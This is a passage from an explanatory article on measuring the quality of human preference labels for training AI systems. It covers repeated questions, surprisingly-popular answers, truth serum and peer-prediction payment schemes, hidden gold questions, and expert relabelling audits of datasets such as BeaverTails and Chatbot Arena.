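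I would trust a hidden true preference least on those topics. If one labeler in five likes short answers and everyone else likes long ones, a model with a single truth per item has to treat the difference as error. If the labeler who likes short answers disagrees with the others on most items, a classic Dawid-Skene model may estimate her accuracy at 20% and then count her choice of A as evidence for B. That makes sense for a labeler who has mixed up the buttons, but when she sincerely prefers short answers, the model counts her preference as evidence for the majority's choice.

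The method can still be useful for preferences. A labeler whose estimated accuracy is near 50% is probably guessing, or at least choosing for reasons unrelated to everyone else's. But before discounting her labels, developers would want to know whether she makes the same choices when shown the same comparisons again.

### Asking the same labeler again

Repeating a question to the same labeler can distinguish random slips from stable differences in taste, which measuring agreement between labelers can't do. In the earlier example, where people split 83 to 17, two different labelers agree 72% of the time under either explanation. If each labeler chooses the less popular summary 17% of the time through random slips, her two answers to the same comparison will also match 72% of the time, but if the split comes from stable differences in taste, they will match every time.

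A high match rate therefore rules out carelessness as the main cause of disagreement, but it doesn't show whether labelers have a stable taste or keep making the same mistake, such as believing that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

A repeated question has to look like a new one, since a labeler who recognizes it may just repeat the answer she remembers. *Video2World* (2026), a test of coding agents that build interactive simulations from videos, gave each of its 12 raters one unannounced repeat, with at least eight other questions in between and the positions randomized again. Eight of the 12 gave the same answer both times. With so few repeats, the 95% interval is about 39% to 86%, and the researchers sensibly didn't exclude anyone based on this check. All three raters agreed on the direction in 31 of the 81 main comparisons, counting ties. Inconsistent raters may explain part of the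 disagreement, but 12 repeats are too few to show how much.

When more time passes between labeling sessions, annotators are less likely to remember their first answers. For *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), annotators gave numerical judgments about ambiguous pictures, and some judged the same pictures again five months later. Their new scores correlated with their old ones at 0.788, while scores from different annotators correlated at 0.63 to 0.68, depending on the version of the task. So some of the disagreement between annotators came from each person's own inconsistency, and some reflected lasting differences between them. Preferences may be more or less stable than these judgments of pictures.

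*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes making this division for preference labels:

total variance = artifact variance + preference variance

The artifact variance comes from people who answer inconsistently, and the preference variance comes from people who each answer consistently but differ from one another. Developers could use the result to discard items or to give inconsistent labelers less weight. However, the formula would count the Sydney mistake as preference variance.

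The right pass rate to require on a consistency check also depends on the items. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models a labeler as either choosing at random or fully committed, but even a committed labeler's choices are probabilistic. If she has an 83% chance of choosing one response and decides independently each time, she will repeat her choice only 72% of the time. Repeating pairs of closely matched responses is therefore a poor way to catch careless labelers. Pairs with a clear favorite work better, since a committed labeler should almost always choose the favorite both times.

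### Asking people to predict the other answers

Majority voting fails when most people are wrong. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) recover the minority's correct answer in some of these cases by also asking each person to predict how others will answer. They then choose the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

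One example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but most people say yes because Philadelphia is large and famous, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who say no tend to know that the capital is Harrisburg and that most people don't know this.

Suppose 60% answer "yes" and 40% answer "no", while the average prediction is 75% "yes" and 25% "no". The correct answer, "no", gets 15 percentage points more than predicted, which makes it the surprisingly popular answer.

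Prelec and colleagues explain the result by imagining two possible worlds: one where Philadelphia is the capital and 90% of people would say yes, and the actual world, where it isn't and 60% do. If respondents know these rates but not which world they are in, they predict a yes vote between 60% and 90%, so the actual yes vote falls below the prediction. The method therefore depends on respondents knowing roughly how people would vote if each answer were true, and on enough of them having evidence for the correct answer.

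The researchers tested the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting overall, and 48% fewer on the capitals. The art prices show why a majority vote can be less accurate than the average voter. An average art professional had a 30% chance of pricing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. They all knew that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted that shared knowledge once for each person.

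The gain was only 14% in the study of general knowledge questions, the only one that used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. The predicted split was between 40% and 60% on 81% of those questions, so the method had few chances to overturn the majority. Crowdworkers labeling responses might also find it hard to predict one another's choices.

Applied to preference labels, the method could favor a curt response that correctly names Canberra as Australia's capital over a polite one that says Sydney, provided that the labelers who know the capital also know how common the mistake is. It wouldn't help with a false claim that no labeler recognizes as false. On questions of style, there may be no correct answer to find. If 40% of labelers prefer bullet points when everyone predicted 25%, bullet points are surprisingly popular, but this shows only that people underestimated how many labelers like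 them.

### Paying for honest answers

Prelec had earlier used the same comparison to reward people. In his *Bayesian truth serum* of 2004, each respondent gives an answer and a prediction, and earns points for both. The answer earns:

score = log(actual share of that answer / predicted share)

where the predicted share is a geometric mean of everyone's predictions. If everyone in the Philadelphia example predicts 75% yes, each no earns log(0.40/0.25) = 0.47 and each yes earns log(0.60/0.75) = −0.22, using natural logarithms. A separate score rewards accurate predictions.

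This rewards truthful answers, rather than merely unusual ones, because the respondent doesn't know the actual shares when she answers. She has only her own opinion to go on, and people generally take their own opinion as a sign that others share it. A labeler who prefers bullet points will therefore expect that preference to be more common than others predict, so reporting it is her best option. The argument requires that the other respondents answer truthfully and predict well, that people's opinions do carry information about other people's opinions, and that there are many respondents.

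Preference projects rarely have many respondents per item, which can be a problem for the truth serum. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which uses the method to train language models rather than to pay labelers, cites a case with three respondents in which truthful answers are no longer the best choice. It also notes that the score has no lower limit when someone predicts 0% or 100%, so its training procedure cuts off extreme predictions.

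*Peer prediction* schemes do without the predictions and pay people according to how their answers correlate with those of others. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) designs one for comparisons. It aims to make telling the truth pay at least as well as any other strategy that everyone might adopt. Labelers would earn just as much if they all swapped their answers in the same way, because their answers would remain equally correlated.

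Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025) note in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that the usual guarantees for peer prediction schemes concern the average score. These guarantees are enough only if each extra point is worth the same to the labeler. Someone who needs to pass a threshold to keep her job might do better with a strategy other than honesty. For two-option questions, Zhang and colleagues propose a scheme in which honesty gives her at least as good a chance of reaching any threshold as a different strategy would. They mention aligning AI systems with human preferences as a use for peer prediction.

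Results with actual crowdworkers are discouraging. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a Mechanical Turk experiment in which researchers showed respondents their possible earnings in a simple peer-prediction game. The respondents soon coordinated on untruthful answers that paid more. The review also reports that people answered more truthfully when researchers simply asked them to introspect.

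Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, show that this problem is unavoidable whenever people can coordinate on a feature that is easier to observe than quality. Preference labelers, for example, can all pick the longer response without reading either one and collect the reward for agreeing. The paper also proves that a simpler scheme gives stronger incentives than a large class of peer-prediction schemes while using fewer trusted evaluations. This scheme usually pays the worker a fixed amount, but occasionally it compares her answer with a trusted evaluator's and pays her according to whether they match.

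## Hidden test questions with known answers

A trusted evaluator doesn't have to wait for a labeler's answer before giving her own. Developers can settle the answers to some items in advance and mix those items in among the ordinary ones without telling the labelers which they are. An item used this way is a *gold question*. The method has four steps:

1. The developers choose or write some items and settle the right answer to each, using a reference book, an expert or their own judgment.
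2. They mix these items in with the ordinary work, on the same screen and in the same format.
3. They calculate each labeler's gold score, which is the share of gold questions she answers correctly.
4. They use the score to pay a bonus, retrain the labeler, stop sending her work, or give her labels less weight.

*All That Glitters is Gold* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2018) describes the default settings of CrowdFlower, a crowdsourcing platform. A worker's first page contained ten gold questions, and each later page contained nine ordinary items and one gold question. To stay on the job, the worker had to answer at least four gold questions and get 70% of them right.

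Reweighting matters when several people label the same item. If their errors are independent and each item has two possible answers, the best weight for a labeler with accuracy a is log(a/(1 − a)). This gives 1.39 for an accuracy of 80%, 0.41 for 60%, and 0 for someone guessing at random. One labeler with 80% accuracy outweighs three with 60% accuracy who all disagree with her. The Dawid-Skene model uses the same weights in this case but has to estimate the accuracies from the labels, while gold questions measure the accuracies directly. Gold questions also reveal when a labeler has mixed up the buttons, because her score will be far below 50%.

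### Attention checks

Survey researchers often use a simpler test, the *attention check*, in which they tell people what to answer. Pei and Yue (2022) give the example "We want to test your attention, so please click on the answer Agree." In another of their examples, people see a question about how they feel, with instructions to ignore it and tick "none of the above".

Someone who fails an attention check has probably not read the instructions. But a labeler who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia can pass every attention check and still choose the wrong response whenever that question comes up. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study were mostly paying attention, yet they missed most of the errors in assertive responses. Automated respondents can also pass attention checks.

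### How many gold questions a score needs

If a labeler answers n gold questions and her true accuracy on such questions is a, the 95% margin of error for her score is about:

1.96 × √(a(1 − a) / n)

For a labeler who is 80% accurate, the 95% margin of error on their score is about 16 percentage points with 25 test questions and 8 points with 100. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. If one labeler, Ana, gets 22 out of 25 right and another, Ben, gets 18, their scores are 88% and 72%. That 16-point difference has a margin of error of about 22 points, so Ben may be just as accurate as Ana.

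Short tests also lead to wrong decisions about which labelers to keep. Someone who chooses at random between two responses has a 5.5% chance of getting at least 8 out of 10 questions right. If she can take the test ten times with new questions, perhaps by opening new accounts, her chance of passing at least once is 43%. The table gives the chance of passing for labelers of different accuracy, with the pass mark fixed at 80%.

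| Pass mark | Guesser | 70% accurate | 80% accurate | 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 out of 10 | 5.5% | 38% | 68% | 93% |
| 20 out of 25 | 0.2% | 19% | 62% | 97% |
| 80 out of 100 | Almost 0% | 2% | 56% | 99.9% |

A ten-question test catches most guessers, but it also fails 7% of labelers who are 90% accurate and passes 38% of those who are 70% accurate. A longer test separates these two groups much better, but no test is long enough to reliably classify a labeler whose accuracy is right at the pass mark.

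*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of gold questions should equal the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. A labeler with 2,500 labels would then answer 50 gold questions, which gives a margin of error of 11 percentage points if the labeler's accuracy is 80%. The rule comes from research on numerical estimates, such as the price of a product, so it may not be the best choice for preference labels.

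Developers can combine the scores of many labelers to estimate the team's accuracy more precisely. But if 40 people answer the same 25 gold questions, the resulting 1,000 answers show how well the team does on those 25 items and are much weaker evidence of how well it does on others.

### Why effort falls toward the pass mark

A labeler who knows that a test decides her pay may change how she works. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* analyzes this with a principal-agent model, which economists use when one party pays another for work it can't fully observe. The principal is the company that wants labels, and the agent is the labeler. The company first announces how it will pay, and the labeler then chooses how much effort to put in.

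For preference labels, one version of the model adds an effort level θ, between 0 and 1, to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ(r(A) − r(B))))

At θ = 1, this is the ordinary formula, and at θ = 0, the labeler is guessing. When A scores two points more than B, she chooses A 88% of the time at full effort (θ = 1) and 73% of the time at half effort (θ = 0.5).

The company estimates an annotator's effort from her answers to n gold questions. It pays her a base wage, plus a bonus if the estimate reaches the pass mark. She weighs the expected pay against the effort, while the company weighs the value of better labels against the wages.

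More gold questions measure a labeler's effort more precisely, so she can safely work closer to the pass mark. If she is nearly certain of the bonus, she can relax a little with almost no added risk, and she saves effort until the added risk of losing the bonus outweighs the saving. Her chance of failing therefore doesn't shrink exponentially with the number of gold questions, as it would if her effort were fixed somewhere above the pass mark.

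The proof begins with a simple case in which each gold answer receives a quality score. The scores vary around the labeler's true quality q with a standard deviation of one point, and she gets the bonus B if their average reaches the pass mark m. The expected extra pay from raising her quality slightly is:

B × √(n / 2π) × exp(−n(q − m)² / 2)

She chooses the quality above the mark at which this equals the extra cost of the effort. For example, suppose the bonus is worth as much to her as the effort of raising her quality by one point, and the mark is low enough for trying to be worthwhile. The formula then gives these results:

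| Gold questions | How far above the mark she works | Her chance of failing | Chance of failing if she kept the margin she chose for 25 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.24 points | 12% | 12% |
| 100 | 0.17 points | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| 400 | 0.10 points | 2.1% | About 1 in a million |

In general, the labeler's chance of failing shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n). The company's loss from being unable to dictate her effort shrinks at least that fast, and the researchers prove that in some cases no pass-or-fail scheme can do better. If the company instead sets an amount for each gold answer and pays the average, the loss shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n, but the company has less control over the labeler's effort.

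A developer who wants labelers to be 90% accurate should therefore set the pass mark only slightly below 90%, and closer to it as the number of gold questions grows. The developer shouldn't expect labelers to comfortably exceed a mark of 75%. These results assume that labelers know the payment rule and precisely weigh effort against pay, but real labelers may take pride in their work or misjudge how close they are to the mark.

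### Choosing the questions

The model implies that the answers to gold questions should be certain, and that the questions should have the same format and distribution as ordinary items. If careful labelers would split evenly between two responses, a developer can't tell them from guessers. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* gives the example of two similar essays on the history of the bed, neither of which is clearly better. If gold questions look different from ordinary items, labelers can put effort into only the gold questions.

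The researchers recommend using between a few tens and a hundred gold questions, and propose using a reward model to find them. The reward model scores both responses to each item, the Bradley-Terry formula converts the scores into a probability, and the developer keeps the items whose probability is furthest from 50%. They tested this on six preference datasets with a reward model called Skywork. For the 10% of items with probabilities furthest from 50%, the response Skywork scored higher matched the existing label more than 90% of the time in most of the datasets. Two other reward models showed a similar pattern.

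They then compared these gold questions with attention checks in an experiment with 90 people recruited through Prolific, a platform for finding research participants. Each person chose the safer response in each of nine pairs. Two of the nine were tests, and anyone who got both right received a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 people, the tests were gold questions chosen using the reward model. The other 45 saw the same two items with an added instruction to select a particular response.

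| Type of test | Accuracy on the other seven items, passed both tests | Accuracy on the other seven items, failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Attention checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The researchers conclude that gold questions are better at identifying good annotators. This is plausible, but the experiment is too small to show it. If we treat the answers as independent, the 4.1-point difference between the two gaps has a standard error of at least 5 points, however many people passed or failed in each group. Two gold questions are also far fewer than the researchers recommend. The experiment varied the kind of test but not the pass mark or the number of tests, so it doesn't show whether annotators reduce their effort as the model predicts.

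"Accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with the dataset's existing labels. The researchers selected items for which a reward model strongly favored the response people had chosen, so the seven ordinary items were fairly easy too. People who failed a gold question still got about four in five of the ordinary items right, so a developer who excluded these people would lose many correct labels.

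People can also fail an attention check by judging well. In one check, a user asks how to make an ex feel bad through social media. One response advises against it, and the other suggests hurtful comments. To pass, people had to follow the added sentence and select the second response. Anyone who missed that sentence and chose the safer response followed the main instructions but lost the bonus.

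### When the gold questions are too easy

The two criteria conflict if the ordinary items include hard ones. The items for which a reward model's predictions are most certain tend to be easy, so a set of them matches the ordinary work in format but not in difficulty.

In the earlier example with 200 misleading items among 1,000, Ana is 95% accurate on the ordinary items but only 80% accurate overall. If all the gold questions resemble the ordinary items, her expected gold score is 95%. Adding more questions of this kind would only measure that 95% more precisely. If a fifth of the gold questions resembled the misleading items, her expected score would be 80%.

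Easy gold questions also do little to distinguish good labelers from bad ones. In *How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014), Abraham, Alonso and colleagues analyzed 250,000 answers from 3,000 workers on Microsoft's internal crowdsourcing platform. They divided the workers into nine groups by error rate and the items into nine by difficulty. The best and worst groups of workers differed by 4 percentage points on the easiest items, 36 points on items of medium difficulty, and 50 points on the hardest.

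Suppose Ana is 98% accurate on easy items and Ben is 94% accurate. Each would need to answer about 180 easy gold questions before we could distinguish that difference from chance. If Ana were 90% accurate on hard items and Ben 40%, a handful of hard questions would be enough.

These figures are somewhat unreliable because Abraham and colleagues counted the majority answer as correct, so some of the workers who scored badly on the hardest items may have been right when most people were wrong. They also sorted the workers and items by the same errors they then compared, which exaggerates the differences somewhat.

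A developer can deal with this problem by adding hard gold questions and reporting the score for each level of difficulty. If the developer knows roughly how common each level is among ordinary items, they can weight the scores by those frequencies to estimate overall accuracy. An expert still has to settle the answers to the hard questions, and the developer may prefer to have the expert relabel ordinary items instead.

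### When the answer key is wrong

If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a labeler who never makes a mistake will score 95%. This does little harm if the errors are random, since they lower the scores of all good labelers by about the same amount, but it does much more harm if some labelers make the same errors as the key.

Reward models can introduce such errors because they learn from people's labels. Suppose a model has learned to score hedged wording low, and it predicts with very high confidence that a confident false response is better than a cautious true one. If that comparison becomes a gold question, a labeler who checks the facts will fail it, and one who judges by tone will pass. The developer may then dismiss the more careful labeler and train the next reward model on the other's labels. Close agreement between the model's high-confidence predictions and existing labels doesn't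 rule this out, because those labels may contain the same mistake.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* suggests having experts review the gold questions the model selects before anyone uses them. Developers can also recheck any gold question that otherwise high-scoring labelers often miss, and let labelers dispute the answer. Disputes are most useful when labelers must give a reason that someone can check.

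### When labelers recognize the questions

Gold questions are expensive, so developers tend to reuse a small set. Checco and colleagues show that workers who compare the questions they have seen can then identify the gold ones by how often they appear, because each ordinary item goes to only a few workers while the same gold questions go to many. This works even if nothing in the wording is unusual.

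In one model of a job with 2,000 ordinary items and 100 gold questions, workers were almost certain to recognize gold questions once 50 workers had started. A larger share of gold questions made them much harder to recognize. When they made up more than 16% of the items and each worker did thirty items, the chance of recognizing one was below 20% after a quarter of the work. The model assumes that all the workers cooperate, so it probably overstates the risk for most projects.

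Gold questions could be easier to spot in preference projects, because most comparisons get only one label. Two labelers who discover they have seen the same item can guess that it is some kind of check. Developers can make this guess less reliable by also sending some ordinary items to several labelers, which shows how often labelers agree. They can also retire gold questions after limited use, or keep the set large enough that few labelers see the same ones.

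People who recognize gold questions may not neglect the other questions. In a later experiment, described in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, Checco, Bates and Demartini gave crowdworkers a tool that flagged items likely to be gold. The crowdworkers spent more time on those items but didn't neglect the others, and the overall quality of their work rose. Recognized gold questions still give a misleading score if a labeler takes more care over them than over the rest.

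### The cost of making gold questions

Abraham and colleagues describe the usual practice of hiring experts to write gold questions as expensive, slow and prone to error. The cost is particularly high for open-ended expert work. Suppose three physicians each review 100 medical comparisons, at 20 minutes per comparison and $150 an hour. The answer key would cost $15,000, and the developer would also have to pay labelers to answer questions that add no new training data. The physicians might still disagree about some of the comparisons, which would make those unsuitable as gold questions.

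One cheaper approach starts with a small set written by experts and uses the crowd to extend it. Abraham and colleagues propose asking one worker after another about an item until one answer has a clear lead. For two possible answers, the rule is to stop after t workers if:

|votes for A − votes for B| ≥ C√t − εt

The developer chooses C and ε to balance cost against errors. With C = 2 and ε = 0.2, three votes are enough if they all agree, but an item with early disagreement needs more. After nine workers, for example, a vote of 7 to 2 would end the process, but 6 to 3 would not. On a set of 800 language questions with ten labels each, a rule of this kind made about as few errors with six labels per item as a majority vote made with all ten. But the rule treats the most common answer as the right one, so a popular misconception could end up in the answer key.

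### Planting a known error

Developers can also make gold questions from work they have already checked. Oleson and colleagues proposed this method in 2011 and called it *programmatic gold*. People audit existing labels to decide what kinds of changes to make, and a program then applies those changes to items with known answers to produce new gold questions.

To make a test question for preference labels, a developer could plant an error in a copy of a response that experts have verified. The developer might name Sydney as the capital of Australia, multiply a drug dose by ten, or reverse an inequality in a proof. If the two versions are otherwise identical, the original is better by any standard that values accuracy, so the developer doesn't need an expert to judge the pair.

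An answer can be certain without being easy to find. A reversed inequality in the fourteenth line of a proof is definitely wrong, but many labelers will miss it. A developer can plant both obvious and subtle errors to measure how labelers' accuracy falls as errors become harder to notice.

Ordinary responses rarely match word for word except in one place, so a labeler may realize that a pair that does is a test and just look for the difference. The developer can reword one version to disguise the test, but then the responses also differ in style, and the rewording might introduce another error. Planted errors also test only for the mistakes that someone thought to plant. A labeler could catch every wrong dose and still fail to notice that a response ignores what the patient asked.

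Generating new versions of the test questions doesn't fully prevent recognition either. Checco and colleagues designed their method to group nearly identical questions, so it could still detect test questions when many are variants of one template.

### Telling labelers the answer

Developers can show a labeler the right answer after she responds to a gold question. This practice, called *visible gold*, trains labelers as well as testing them. OpenAI trained new labelers in a similar way in 2020.

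Hettiachchi and colleagues tested visible gold on a task in which crowdworkers drew boxes around every face in a photograph. Workers were less accurate when there were more faces. The researchers tried paying more for photographs with more faces, paying bonuses afterward, splitting the task into parts, having workers improve one another's boxes, and giving feedback through visible gold. Only visible gold improved quality.

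One study compared several versions of visible gold on a task where workers drew boxes around faces. Testing workers both at the start and during the job kept quality higher than doing only one, and warnings and bonuses tied to the results helped further. The best version improved the accuracy of the boxes by 7.5% compared with no visible gold. The gain might be smaller for preference labels, because most preference comparisons have a much less clear right answer than drawing a box around a face.

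A gold question can't fairly test a labeler who has already seen its answer. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite earlier research showing that feedback can also bias labelers toward the examples used, and that an even mix of answers works best in one kind of task. If the longer response is correct in most gold questions, labelers may learn to choose the longer response. For preference labels, developers therefore need to balance the length, tone and format of the correct responses, as well as which side of the screen they appear on.

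A developer can train labelers on one set of visible questions and measure their accuracy on a separate hidden set. But if the same people wrote both answer keys, both could contain the same mistake. Labelers would then learn the mistake from the visible questions and score higher on the hidden ones by repeating it.

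## Relabelling a sample by experts

Developers can check labels on items with no known answer by drawing a sample and having experts judge those items again, which is called *expert relabelling*. The experts need more knowledge, more time or better tools than the original labelers. An auditor then compares the experts' choices with the labels already in the dataset.

### Designing the audit

The simplest way to get one figure for the whole dataset is to have experts relabel a random sample. If they agree with 80% of the labels on 400 random items, the 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points, whether the dataset holds ten thousand labels or a million.

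A random sample contains few examples of anything rare, though. If 5% of the items are medical questions, 400 random items will include only about 20 of them. The auditor can instead sample 200 medical items and 200 others, and weight each group by its share of the dataset. If experts match 70% of the medical labels and 85% of the rest, the estimate for the whole dataset is:

0.05 × 70% + 0.95 × 85% ≈ 84%

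The unweighted average would be 77.5%, which describes only the sample, not the whole dataset. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) deliberately oversampled a rare kind of response for an expert check, and they warn that their sample can't show how common such responses are.

Experts should choose the better response before they see the existing label. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), researchers asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare responses. When a participant's choice differed from that of the language model GPT-4, the researchers showed them GPT-4's judgment and explanation. Participants called the judgment reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. Some of those changes may have been improvements, but in an audit they would inflate agreement with the existing labels. Suppose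 experts match 75% of the labels when they can't see them. If they saw the labels and changed their choice to match in 34% of the remaining cases, agreement would rise to 83.5% although the labels were no better. The effect would probably be smaller if experts saw only the label, without an explanation.

Experts also shouldn't know which model wrote each response, because they might judge it by the model's reputation. Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers, shows the models' names only after visitors vote, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). An expert who uses these models every day may still recognize one by its style.

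Experts who work as quickly as labelers may also be misled by confident wording. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes an audit of the website's votes in which experts checked facts with a search engine and took three to five minutes per comparison. At four minutes each, 400 comparisons would take one expert about 27 hours. Reference answers can save time, but a mistake in one can mislead every expert who relies on it.

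A second expert can catch the first one's mistakes, and a third can settle the cases where they disagree. If each expert is 90% accurate on items with two options and their errors are independent, the first two agree on 82% of the items and are right about nearly 99% of those. The third decides the other 18%, and the overall accuracy is 97.2%. A majority vote of three experts is equally accurate but takes three judgments per item instead of an average of 2.18. However, the third expert never sees the items on which the first two made the same mistake, so those errors remain.

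Experts should also record their reasons, because a mismatch alone doesn't show what went wrong. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 model responses to prompts about mental health. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a score of 2 out of 5 for how well they made clear the limits of an AI system. In an interview, this psychiatrist explained that a response got a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Another psychiatrist was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Both rules are coherent, so a developer who had heard these reasons would know that the instructions needed to specify one of them, whereas the scores alone might have suggested carelessness.

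### Correcting for the experts' own mistakes

Experts make mistakes too, so the share of labels they match is not the same as the labelers' accuracy. Suppose each item has two responses, exactly one of which is right. If the experts' errors are independent of the labelers', the match rate follows the same formula as agreement between two labelers. Solving that formula for the labelers' accuracy a, with a match rate of m and experts whose accuracy is e, gives:

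a = (m + e − 1) / (2e − 1)

If experts are 90% accurate and agree with 80% of the labels, the labelers' accuracy is 0.70 / 0.80, or 87.5%. This is higher than the agreement rate because some of the disagreements are the experts' mistakes.

The estimated number of wrong labels changes if the experts share some of the labelers' mistakes. In a sample of 1,000 items, the experts are wrong on 100 and disagree with the labelers on 200. Exactly one side is wrong in each disagreement. If the two groups share k errors, the experts are wrong in 100 − k of the disagreements and the labelers are wrong in the other 100 + k. The labelers are also wrong on the k items where both groups made the same mistake, so they are wrong on 100 + 2k items in total.

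| Experts' errors that labelers share, out of 100 | Labelers' errors in 1,000 items | Labelers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90% |
| 12.5 (independent errors) | 125 | 87.5% |
| 50 | 200 | 80% |
| 100 | 300 | 70% |

The same audit result is therefore compatible with any accuracy from 70% to 90%. The uncorrected match rate of 80% equals the labelers' accuracy only if they share exactly half of the experts' errors. That is far more overlap than chance would produce, but it could happen if both groups trust fluent answers or work from the same misleading instructions.

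The correction also depends heavily on how accurate the experts are. With independent errors and the same 80% match, labelers would be 83% accurate if the experts were 95% accurate, but 93% accurate if the experts were only 85% accurate. Dividing by 2e − 1 also magnifies sampling error. If the experts are 90% accurate, the margin of error on 400 items grows from about 4 percentage points to about 5.

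### Accepting and rejecting batches

Developers can also use relabelling to decide whether to accept a vendor's work. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, describe how researchers at Peking University did this for a dataset about the safety and helpfulness of responses to provocative questions:

1. The vendor picked 70 labelers from about 200 candidates. Each had to match at least 90% of the researchers' answers on a test.
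2. The vendor's own quality team reviewed every finished batch.
3. The researchers sampled at least 10% of each batch and accepted it if they agreed with at least 90% of the sampled labels.
4. At least two researchers had to inspect a batch before the team could reject it.

With a threshold like this, some batches will wrongly pass or fail by chance. Suppose a batch has 1,000 labels and the researchers check 100. A batch with a true agreement rate of 85% has about a 10% chance of passing, and one with a rate of 92% has about an 18% chance of failing.

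The researchers rejected every batch in the first two weeks. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. Ji and colleagues attribute much of the rise to a change in the task. Labelers had originally judged safety and ranked the responses in one step. Under the new procedure, they answered separate questions about 14 kinds of harm before ranking the responses.

If the researchers' intent is the reference standard, this is a real rise in accuracy. The labelers had misunderstood what the researchers meant by a harmless response, and simpler questions helped them understand it. But the vendor also discussed labelers' questions with the researchers almost daily, so labelers had many chances to learn the inspectors' opinions on hard cases. The researchers worried that demanding 100% agreement could introduce more of their own biases.

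The rise in agreement is weak evidence about factual accuracy. Labelers had written instructions to ignore correctness when ranking helpfulness, and to count false statements as harmful only if they concerned safety, law or morality. In one example from the instructions, a user asks what happened on January 6th, and the response describes a presidential election in Ukraine. The example is classified as safe, with an acknowledgement that the information is wrong. A labeler who marked it as unsafe because it was false would have lowered the agreement rate.

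The rise also can't apply equally to all the labels. In the larger released version of the dataset, two labelers agreed on 81.7% of the safe-or-unsafe labels, but on only 62.4% of the helpfulness comparisons and 60.9% of the harmlessness comparisons. If labelers matched the researchers on 90% of comparisons, they would agree with one another on at least 80% on average. Only the safety labels reach that level, so the 88% to 92% probably describes mainly those labels, unless the researchers happened to inspect much easier comparisons.

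A better test would be to have early and late batches relabelled by outside experts who had the written instructions but had never spoken to the inspectors. If the late labels also matched the outsiders' labels better than the early ones did, the labelers would have learned more than the inspectors' unwritten opinions. But the outsiders would still be following the same instructions, including the one to ignore correctness.

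### Expert checks of crowd votes

Researchers have wanted to know whether visitors to Chatbot Arena vote carefully, since they are unpaid and choose their own prompts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* can serve here only as a benchmark for expert agreement, because its experts did not check the visitors' votes. They judged answers to 80 set questions, not to the visitors' own prompts.

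*Chatbot Arena* reports a direct check in which two experts, both graduate students at Berkeley, relabeled randomly chosen battles between GPT-4-Turbo and each of two weaker models. The published percentages are consistent with a sample of 160 battles for each pair. *VisionArena* (2024) reports a similar check, in which doctoral students reviewed votes on conversations that include images.

| Comparisons | Sample | Crowd with experts | Experts with each other |
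|---|---|---|---|
| MT-bench questions, first turn, without ties | 479 votes | Not tested | 81% |
| GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13B | About 160 battles | 72.8% and 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo | About 160 battles | 73.8% and 83.1% | 79.4% |
| *VisionArena*, without ties | 100 battles | 72% | 77% |

With 160 battles, an agreement rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 6 points. *Chatbot Arena* attributes the disagreements between experts mostly to prompts with no single right answer, and the crowd's lower agreement with experts mostly to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. Voter error is a better explanation for the Llama battles than for the GPT-3.5-Turbo battles, where the second expert agreed with the crowd more often than with the first expert.

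The percentages are also less reassuring than they look, because GPT-4-Turbo won most of the battles. Someone who always chose it over GPT-3.5-Turbo would have matched the first expert 82.5% of the time and the second 89.4%, more often than the crowd did. If nobody chose a tie, the published rates imply that the crowd preferred GPT-3.5-Turbo in 38 of the 160 battles, the first expert in 28 and the second in 17. Both experts preferred it in only six, so they mostly disagreed about which battles it won.

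The votes can rank the models correctly even if many individual votes are wrong. A reward model trained on the same votes needs more than a correct ranking, because it has to learn why the weaker model's response was sometimes better.

### How far specialists agree

The experts in these checks had more time than the crowd workers, but they weren't necessarily specialists in the subject of each prompt. Since 2025, several studies have measured agreement among people with professional training.

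*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) had ten physicians judge whether models' answers were correct. Pairs of physicians agreed on 80% to 89% of the answers, depending on the model, with an average kappa of 0.61. Some of the raw agreement came from the weaker models, whose answers were wrong so often that two physicians could frequently agree by chance.

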